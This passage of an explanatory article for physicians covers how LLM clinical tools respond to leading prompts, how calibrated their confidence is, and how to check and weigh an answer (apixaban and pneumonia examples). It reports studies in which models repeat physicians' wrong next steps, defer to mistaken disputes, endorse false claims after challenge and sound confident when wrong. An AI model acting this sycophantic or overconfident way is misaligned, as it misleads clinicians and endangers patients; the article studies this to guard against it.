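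Lopez and colleagues therefore also tested a poor list, which left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the experts' next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The correct diagnosis then appeared 5.4 points less often than when the model was given only the case, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. The outputs also repeated many of the bad next steps as part of the model's own analysis, so a physician reading one couldn't tell that the model was repeating her own suggestion.

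Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no treatment questions, the tool is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer 63.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.85) and on the wrong one 3.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.15). When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time.

Suppose the tool repeats her stated view on half of the questions and answers the rest independently. They agree on a right answer 69.4% of the time and on a wrong one 14.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time. If the tool always repeats her view, that figure falls to 75%, the same as her accuracy without the tool. She cannot tell from the screen whether the tool has repeated her view or given a second opinion.

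### Which models resisted and what longer reasoning changed

The poor list affected Gemini 3 Pro least. Its rate of including the correct diagnosis barely changed at either reasoning setting tested, while the rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 points for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each repeated 78% of the bad next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher setting.

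Longer reasoning helped some models. The poor list lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points when the model answered without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern.

Longer reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute the model's final diagnosis. When GPT-5 was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it kept its answer 54% of the time without reasoning and up to 94% with it. When GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer 86% of the time without reasoning and as little as 26% with it. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis almost every time, whether or not that diagnosis was correct.

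A model that rarely changes its answer can still give a useful second opinion, but there is little point in arguing with it. A model that always defers to the physician is useful only before it has seen her view. The researchers tested these models in December 2025 and January 2026, so the rankings will soon be out of date. A physician using a commercial product may not know which model or reasoning setting it uses, but she controls what she types.

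### Whether to look at the AI's answer first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly tested the order in which physicians form a view and consult the AI. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a GPT-4 system that the researchers had prompted to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences.

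The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. Physicians who didn't know where each answer came from graded the results:

| Condition | Average score |
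|---|---|
| Physician's own answer, before any AI | 75% |
| AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Own answer first, then AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who saw the AI's analysis afterward. As in the CORA study, some of their rise to 82% may come simply from taking a second look.

Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, though the estimate favoured AI first by 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That result deserves serious attention, but it is one of several comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory.

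Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first, could explain the 8.9 points. The physicians who answered first may have stuck to their answers, or the AI may have given those answers too much weight, making its analysis less useful to them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not.

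Lopez and colleagues later gave GPT-4o 25 answers from this trial in which the physician had missed the diagnosis. On one case, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 162 of 180 runs without these answers and in 4 of 180 with them. On three other cases, the answers made no difference.

One group formed a view first and told the tool about it, and the other did neither, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The four steps require physicians to write down a view and keep it from the tool, which nobody in the trial did. That combination should keep the tool's answer independent while giving the physician something to compare it with, but it still needs to be tested in a trial.

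Looking at the AI's answer first makes the most sense when the tool is better than the physician. In this trial the AI alone scored 12 points above the unaided physicians, so being drawn towards its answers mostly helped them. Looking first also keeps the physician from anchoring on her own first idea, which is a real risk because dermatologists in earlier studies turned down many correct suggestions.

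The argument for forming a view first depends on cases where the tool is wrong. Unlike Qazi's team, Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial provides little evidence about those cases. A doctor who reads "5 mg twice a day" before thinking about the dose may never consider whether this patient needs less.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, offer some evidence of anchoring on the AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on display. Researchers often measure the pull of such advice as:

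weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more so under time pressure.

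Equal weighting is usually sensible when the adviser is independent and about as good as oneself. It is more worrying that experts abandoned a correct earlier estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. They had probably forgotten their first estimates after two weeks, so we can't tell from this study whether a fresh written estimate would have protected them.

Forming a view first also takes time. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Physicians in the trial had to write out three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A one-line plan should take much less time, and that time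 seems well spent on a prescription that could cause a serious bleed.

### A leading and a neutral version of one question

A hurried doctor might type:

> We're starting my 84-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation on the standard 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. Are we happy with that?

A neutral version takes longer to type:

> An 84-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation without valve disease. She weighs 55 kg, and her creatinine last week was 1.1 mg/dL. She takes amlodipine and atorvastatin, has no drug allergies and has never had a serious bleed. What are the options for preventing a stroke, including no drug treatment, and what dose of each drug would suit her? Which facts would change your answer, and which of them are missing here?

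The leading version presents the prescription as already decided. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about everyday choices, such as a cat's name or a job offer. Saying "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. These choices had no right answer, so the effect may differ in size for drug doses. The neutral version avoids the problem by not naming a preferred drug or dose.

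"Are we happy with that?" is a request for a shared opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on general factual questions, using 21 ways of stating an opinion. The wording that reduced accuracy most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. No other wording lowered it by more than 16 points, not even one that began with "We think" but ended by asking what "you" think. The closing question probably caused much of the drop, since X is almost a literal answer to what "we" think.

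The word "standard" gives a reason for the dose that doesn't apply to this patient. A reason can make a wrong suggestion more or less persuasive, depending on the model. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17% of the time when the clinician merely asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% without. A physician therefore can't stop her preferred answer from swaying the model by adding or omitting reasons.

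The leading version also leaves out weight and creatinine, so the tool would have to ask for them or assume them. It prompts a yes or no about one dose, whereas the neutral version allows for another drug or none. The neutral version ends with a request for any missing facts, in case the doctor's list was incomplete.

### Sharing the plan after the first answer

Once the doctor has an independent answer, she can show the tool her own plan and ask for criticism. Lopez and colleagues found that it helped to begin with a statement that expressed doubt ("I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case") and asked for an independent analysis. With GPT-5, this statement removed the 10.4-point loss from the poor list and kept the benefit of the good one, but it didn't reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

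Sounding unsure may not be enough to keep a model from simply agreeing with the doctor. Seo and colleagues found that "I am not very sure that the answer is X" swayed models least, but Parikh found that ending a statement with "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than ending it with "right?". Both can be true because it is easier to agree that something is "maybe" the better choice, especially when either choice is defensible. The doctor should therefore state her doubt separately and ask what is wrong with the plan, rather than add "maybe?" to it.

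She should be even more careful if she disagrees with the answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions with false claims that a physician had checked. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of runs when it came with the original question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer. The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% across models. The odds of endorsing the claim were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. An earlier study had found more errors when the false claim came at the start, so it isn't settled which position leads to more errors.

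If the tool recommends 2.5 mg and the doctor expected 5 mg, she can ask which facts about the patient should determine the choice between the two doses. If she instead writes that, as a physician, she is sure it should be 5 mg, she learns nothing about the dose when the tool agrees.

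## Checking how reliable a particular answer is

The doctor with the apixaban question now has an answer on her screen and has to judge how likely it is to be right for this patient. Five checks can help her:

1. Has anyone tested the tool on this kind of question and patient?
2. Did the tool have the facts it needed?
3. Does the answer stay the same when she rewords the question in a fresh session?
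4. Does the cited source exist, cover patients like hers and support the claim?
5. Does an independent source, such as the drug label, a guideline or a pharmacist, agree?

None of these checks uses the tone of the answer, because the tone tells her very little.

### Why an assured tone carries little information

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

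Suppose after "The recommended dose is", the model gives "5 mg" a probability of 55% and "2.5 mg" a probability of 40%. If the software picks "5 mg", the doctor reads "The recommended dose is 5 mg twice daily." She would read the same sentence if the probability were 99%. Medical texts usually state doses without qualification, so a model that learned from them does too, whether or not the dose is right.

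Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared models' token probabilities with the confidence the models stated when asked, using 2,487 US exam questions. All the models tended to be overconfident, and token probabilities were generally the better guide to whether an answer was right, though the difference was small for GPT-4o, the best of the models. Chat tools don't normally display these probabilities, so the doctor can only ask the model how sure it is.

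### How researchers measure calibration

To find out whether stated confidence deserves belief, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here are ten answers from an imaginary model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each group by its share of the answers:

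ECE = (5/10 × 0.30) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.25

A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0. The ECE ignores whether each gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence, so some researchers also report the average confidence minus the average accuracy, which *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) calls calibration bias. Here it is only 5 points (75% − 70%), because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other nearly cancel out.

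Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then, in a second prompt, rated the certainty of its answer from 0 to 100. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general benchmark published in July, includes some newer models. The table gives the ECE from both, where available:

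| Model | Medical questions (Boie and colleagues) | General questions (*ConfidenceBench*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Pro on the general questions) | 0.094 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | – |

Even the newest of these models already have successors, and a model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error on the medical questions, but nearly twice that error on the general ones. Accurate models aren't always well calibrated either: Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model on the medical questions, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth of six in calibration. The best-calibrated entrant in *ConfidenceBench* was a human tester.

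Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged across the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so the specialty itself may not be the cause. Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 90% confidence, the share it gets right will typically differ from 90% by about five percentage points.

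ECE doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions will be. A model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets all ten right has an ECE of 0.10 and no errors. If it instead gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, its ECE is 0, but ten of its confident answers are wrong, and a doctor reading one answer can't tell whether it is one of those ten.

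### Stated confidence and explanations in practice

Exam questions with fixed options may make models' confidence look more reliable than it is. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested older models on radiology text written for patients and found almost no correlation between their confidence and their accuracy (at most 0.124, where 1 would be perfect). The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. The clinical answers physicians read are closer to this free text than to multiple choice. High stated confidence therefore doesn't justify skipping the other checks, though low stated confidence is still a reason for the doctor to examine an answer more closely.

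Showing people an AI's predicted probability can make them less ready to accept its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. Those who saw the probability recovered from the AI's wrong answers 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read an LLM's explanation. But they also agreed with the AI's right answers less often (75.8% against 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

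Explanations may work better for readers who can judge them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, so some of the 7.2 points may come from better advice.

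Lay people seem to be worse off. According to a news report in Digital Health Insights on a study of skin conditions, an LLM's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A physician asking about a field she doesn't know may read an explanation more like a lay person than a specialist.

The doctor also should not treat her own certainty as a check. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians a tool that highlights signs of autism in patient records. The clinicians' confidence was high whether the tool's suggestion was right or wrong. The trainees got every case wrong when the tool did, though this result rests on only a handful of decisions.

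### Whether the tool was tested on cases like this one

The first check is whether this product has been tested on this kind of question. A result for one tool is little evidence about another, even when both answer medical questions in similar prose. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. They tested OpenEvidence separately and found that it tended to err in the safer direction. Neither result shows how well either tool adjusts a dose.

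Marc Succi, a Harvard radiologist who tested 21 LLMs on 29 written cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks score final answers or use exam-style questions, whereas real care happens in steps, as information changes. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that an LLM's prescription for an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg is right.

Ideally, the tool would show how often it had been right on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this based on an experiment with 272 participants. It reports that people made better decisions when shown the system's performance on similar past cases, but not when shown its overall accuracy.

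The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, according to *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), evidently the original account of the experiment. They guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, while a control group worked alone. Some of those with the AI saw only its predictions. Others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people. Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, which physicians rarely do.

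The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Behzad and colleagues say that any information about the AI's performance led to better results than none, which seems to contradict the later claim about overall accuracy. The 2026 article says the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that this figure was above 80% whenever the confidence score was. Both figures were therefore high in those cases, so the similar-case figure can't have helped by flagging the AI's error.

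*Medical Research Archives* labels the 2026 article as peer-reviewed, but the article's page lists a submission date of 25 September and a publication date of 30 September. If those dates are right, reviewers had at most five days, so the peer-review label adds little reassurance. The recommendation is sensible on general grounds, but the experiment is weak evidence that it would help physicians.

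A clinic can build a rough record by noting which of the tool's dose answers turned out to be right, but it needs many answers. If the first 20 are all right, the true error rate could still be about 14%, because a tool with that rate gets 20 in a row right about one time in 20.

### Whether the tool had the facts it needed

For the second check, the doctor compares what she typed with the patient's chart, looking for missing facts and wrong units. A creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, for example, is about 97 µmol/L, the unit used in many countries. Then she checks whether the recommendation takes the facts into account. An answer may include the patient's weight of 55 kg and still give the dose for a heavier person.

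This check catches omissions and typing errors, but not facts that are also missing from the chart, such as the ibuprofen the patient buys without a prescription, which would raise her risk of bleeding on apixaban.

US guidance gives some developers a reason to supply information for these first two checks. Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several legal criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the most relevant one, which requires that the software be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a revised interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support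 Software* (2026).

To meet the criterion, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify:

- the intended use
- the patient population
- the required inputs
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language

A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient, along with what is known and unknown. The doctor can look up the stated population for the first check and the required inputs for the second. If the tool requires a weight and she never entered one, she can spot the problem without knowing anything about apixaban.

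These are recommendations for keeping software outside device regulation, not duties that apply to every chatbot a physician might use. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the January guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. This change may make checking harder, because a physician who sees only one option has to ask for the alternatives herself.

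### Rewording the question in a fresh session

An LLM's answer depends partly on chance, because the software picks among likely tokens, and partly on the wording of the question. The doctor can test both by opening a new session and asking again with the same facts in a different order, still without naming the dose she prefers. The session has to be new because the model's input would otherwise include its earlier answer. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* used a similar method, putting every question in two wordings with the same meaning and scoring them separately.

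If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the doctor should rely on neither until she has found out why. Agreement is harder to interpret. If the model gives the wrong dose in 30% of sessions, three fresh sessions will all be wrong less than 3% of the time (0.3³), so repeating the question will usually expose the problem. But if it gives the wrong dose in 95% of sessions, perhaps because it misapplies the rule about weight, all three will be wrong 86% of the time.

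*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) found this second kind of failure when it used agreement across repeated answers as a measure of confidence. Even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave consistent answers far more often than their accuracy justified. Repeating a question can therefore show that an answer is unstable, but getting the same answer each time doesn't confirm that it is correct.

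### Checking a citation

A fabricated reference is the easiest fault to find because the link fails or leads to a different paper. Finding the other faults takes some reading. Dermatologists in the CORA study often accepted wrong answers that a passage seemed to support, so a physician needs to do more than confirm that the passage covers the same topic.

For the apixaban answer, the doctor opens the source and looks for three things:

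- **The patients.** She checks the age range, the kidney function and the reasons for excluding people. If a trial enrolled few patients over 80, or few who weighed less than 60 kg, its average result may not apply to hers.
- **The exact claim.** She finds the sentence or table that contains the dose. A guideline may recommend apixaban in one paragraph and give the conditions for a lower dose several pages later, or leave them to the drug label.
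- **The comparison and outcome.** A trial that compared apixaban with warfarin can't show how 5 mg compares with 2.5 mg in a small, elderly patient.

This check can also miss problems. The doctor sees only the sources the tool chose, so she won't notice a newer trial with a different result, or a safety warning, if the tool didn't retrieve it. Even if the cited passage is accurate and supports the sentence beside it, another sentence with no citation may be wrong.

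### Independent sources and agreement between models

The drug label is the fastest independent source for a dose. The doctor can check the age and weight criteria on the apixaban label and see within a minute that 5 mg is wrong for this patient. A pharmacist may also notice an interaction or a duplicate prescription that the doctor didn't think to ask about.

The label gives the dose of a blood thinner but doesn't establish whether this patient should take one at all. A guideline addresses that question for typical patients and may not reflect recent trials. If the tool based its answer on the same guideline, checking the guideline confirms only that the tool reported it correctly. A colleague who looked up the answer in the same tool isn't an independent source either.

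Asking a second AI model feels like consulting another independent source, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The value of their agreement depends on how many of their ten errors they share:

| Errors in common | Questions on which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (as expected if errors are independent) | 82 | 81 (98.8%) |
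| 5 of 10 | 90 | 85 (94.4%) |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 90 (90%) |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing. Models can make the same errors because they learn from much of the same published text, in which the standard dose appears far more often than the exceptions. They also get the same question from the same doctor, so if she leaves out the patient's weight, both are likely to recommend 5 mg. She can't tell how much their errors overlap on questions like hers. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

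### A traffic light built from several models

Qazi and colleagues tested an automated version of this cross-model check in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. They randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two added signals.

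One signal was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks. The other was a rating for the particular case, shown as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of three models' confidence in the recommendation. Two were outside models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the trial's registry entry, the third was to be GPT-5.1 itself.

The light was red when the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only when it reached 100%, and orange in between. Averaging can hide a strong objection. For example, with a benchmark accuracy of 90% and ratings of 100%, 100% and 75%, the average would be 91.7% and the light would be orange.

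Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, since the same team's earlier trial showed that 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from lowering scores. But the interval includes gains too small to matter, and the researchers tested the two signals together, so it's unclear which one helped. No group saw randomly coloured lights, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful rather than the information in the colours.

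The planted errors are a bigger concern for clinical use, because another LLM may spot them fairly easily. In practice, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and other models are more likely to share those. A green light on a shared error could do more harm than no light, because it would give the physician a reason to stop checking. A trial that used the model's natural mistakes, as the CORA study did, would show how serious this problem is.

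### A two-minute and a ten-minute version

A physician can't run all five checks on every answer. The two-minute version suits a familiar question where a mistake would do little harm or would show up in time to correct it, such as which moisturiser to use for dry skin. The ten-minute version suits an unusual patient, a question outside her field, or a decision that could cause serious harm before the next visit. The times are estimates and don't come from trials.

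| Check | Two minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on such cases | Skip for a familiar question | Look up the tool's stated population and any test on similar questions |
| Facts | Compare the question with the chart | Also ask the patient about non-prescription drugs and anything missing from the chart |
| Rewording | Skip | Ask again in a fresh session, with the facts in a different order |
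| Citation | Open the main source and find the sentence that supports the recommendation | Also check its patients, comparison and outcome |
| Independent source | Look up the dose or other deciding fact in the label or guideline | Read both, and call a pharmacist or specialist if doubt remains |

A clinician who has time for only one check should usually consult an independent source, because it can expose a wrong answer whatever caused the error. In an emergency she may not have even two minutes, and the hospital's protocol or a colleague at the bedside is then a better source than an answer she can't check.

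For the apixaban question, the two-minute check is enough to catch the wrong dose. The doctor should still do the ten-minute check, because the decision could lead to a stroke or a serious bleed, and she can't tell from the label whether the drug's benefit outweighs its risk for this patient.

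## Deciding whether to follow the recommendation

In the apixaban case, the drug label clearly contradicted the AI's answer and settled the dose. Most AI answers aren't contradicted so clearly. Checking one usually leaves a physician somewhat more or less confident in it, and she still has to decide what to do. Physicians already make such decisions with blood tests and scans, which are also sometimes wrong. They work out how much a result changes the probability of disease, and then whether the new probability justifies treatment.

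### Treating the answer as a test result

A general practitioner sees a patient with a fever and a cough. About 10% of such patients in her practice have pneumonia. She enters her notes into an AI tool, which reports that the patient has pneumonia. Suppose the tool reports pneumonia for 90% of patients who have it (its sensitivity) and does not report it for 80% of those who don't (its specificity).

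Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have pneumonia. The tool outputs "pneumonia" for 90 of them and for 180 of the 900 who don't have it. So 90 of the 270 patients with that output, or 33%, have pneumonia.

Odds give the same result in one line. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the answer appears in patients with the disease divided by how often it appears in patients without it. A ratio of 1 means the answer doesn't change the probability of disease. Here the ratio is 90% ÷ 20%, or 4.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/9 by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The Epic sepsis alert fired for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, a ratio of only about 1.9.

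Physicians rarely know the ratio for an answer in prose. To calculate it, someone has to run the tool on many patients whose diagnosis is known and count the answers. That is easy for an alert, which either fires or doesn't. But an LLM may call pneumonia likely, put it third in a list of five or suggest an X-ray to rule it out. Each of these answers has its own ratio, which also changes with the model version and with what the physician types. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites a review which found that evaluations of clinical LLMs rarely report uncertainty. The paper adds that regulators and professional bodies now expect developers to describe uncertainty case by case.

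The general practitioner can still work backwards. Raising her estimate from 10% to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that the tool names pneumonia nine times as often in patients who have it as in patients with only a bad cold. If she doubts that it does, she shouldn't raise her estimate that far.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the general practitioner had already examined the patient and suspected pneumonia herself, and that her judgment is as accurate as the tool's. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 twice, once for her judgment and once for the tool's, would give 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but this is valid only if the two make their errors independently.

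The second multiplication is valid only if her errors and the tool's are independent, and they can't be, because her notes are part of the tool's input. If she wrote down crackles in the right lung that come from an old scar, that note will skew both her judgment and the tool's output.

For a second opinion, the right ratio is the one among patients in whom she already suspects pneumonia. Suppose that in this group the tool flags pneumonia in 95% of those who have it and 60% of those who don't, which is compatible with the same overall sensitivity and specificity. The ratio is then about 1.6, and a positive result raises the probability of pneumonia from 33% to 44%.

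Radiologists appear to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays to professional radiologists with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The paper's August 2026 version reports that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participants, judged against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, while seeing the history did.

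The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model in which radiologists make two errors fitted their behaviour best: they gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A person who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it, so only the second error can make AI assistance harmful by itself. In the experiment, AI predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

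The benefit of the clinical history also suggests that a physician adds most to an AI answer by considering evidence the AI didn't have. For the general practitioner, rereading her own notes adds less than considering anything she noticed but didn't type, such as how ill the patient looks.

### The thresholds for treating and testing

Whether 33% or 44% is high enough to prescribe an antibiotic depends on what the patient stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability of pneumonia, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p reaches the treatment threshold:

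treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If treatment helps a patient with pneumonia four times as much as it harms a patient who doesn't have pneumonia, then H is 1, B is 4 and the threshold is 20%. A 33% probability of pneumonia is above that threshold, so the general practitioner should prescribe if her only options are to treat or not.

She can also send the patient for an X-ray. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when such a test is worth doing. A physician who tests first and treats only after a positive result gains p × sensitivity × B. She loses (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H from treating false positives, plus T, the harm of the test itself (here a trip, a delay and a little radiation). Comparing that result with doing nothing gives one threshold, and comparing it with treating straight away gives the other:

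testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

When the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. When it is above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

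Suppose the X-ray has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a harm of 0.05 on the same scale as H and B. The thresholds are then about 3% and 67%. The general practitioner's decision now depends on how far she trusts the tool as a second opinion:

| Her view of the tool's answer | Probability of pneumonia | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of her own judgment | 69% | Prescribe without an X-ray |
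| Partly repeats her own judgment | 44% | X-ray first |
| Adds nothing | 33% | X-ray first |

Doubt about the AI has moved the patient from "treat" to "test", although the tool's answer is the same in every row.

The calculation also shows when there is little point in consulting the tool. Its output can change a decision only if it moves the probability across a threshold. If the tool partly duplicates her own judgment and its output is "no pneumonia", the probability falls to about 6%, which is still above the testing threshold, so she would order the X-ray whatever the output.

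The numbers in this example are invented. In practice, B and H are rough judgments, and rougher when studies of the treatment conflict. The formulas also treat every test result as either positive or negative, but many tests give a graded result that a physician can read more or less strictly depending on the patient. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification leads to too little testing, so a patient just outside the two thresholds may still need the test.

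### When the physician and the tool disagree

Sometimes the physician prefers one of two options and the tool recommends the other. Suppose she is right on 80% of such questions, the tool is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, only the tool is right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2) and only the physician is right on 8 (0.8 × 0.1). The tool is therefore right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69%.

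If the tool is right only 70% of the time on this kind of patient, it alone is right on 14 questions and she alone is right on 24. It now wins 14 of 38 disagreements, or 37%. A short formula covers both cases:

odds that the tool is right when they disagree = tool's odds of being right ÷ physician's odds of being right

With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the odds are 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1, in favor of the more accurate party when the two disagree. The comparison should use each party's accuracy on this kind of patient, not its average accuracy. The physician's accuracy also has to be estimated for the question at hand. If the question lies outside her field and she would be right only 60% of the time, even the tool with 70% accuracy is right in 61% of disagreements.

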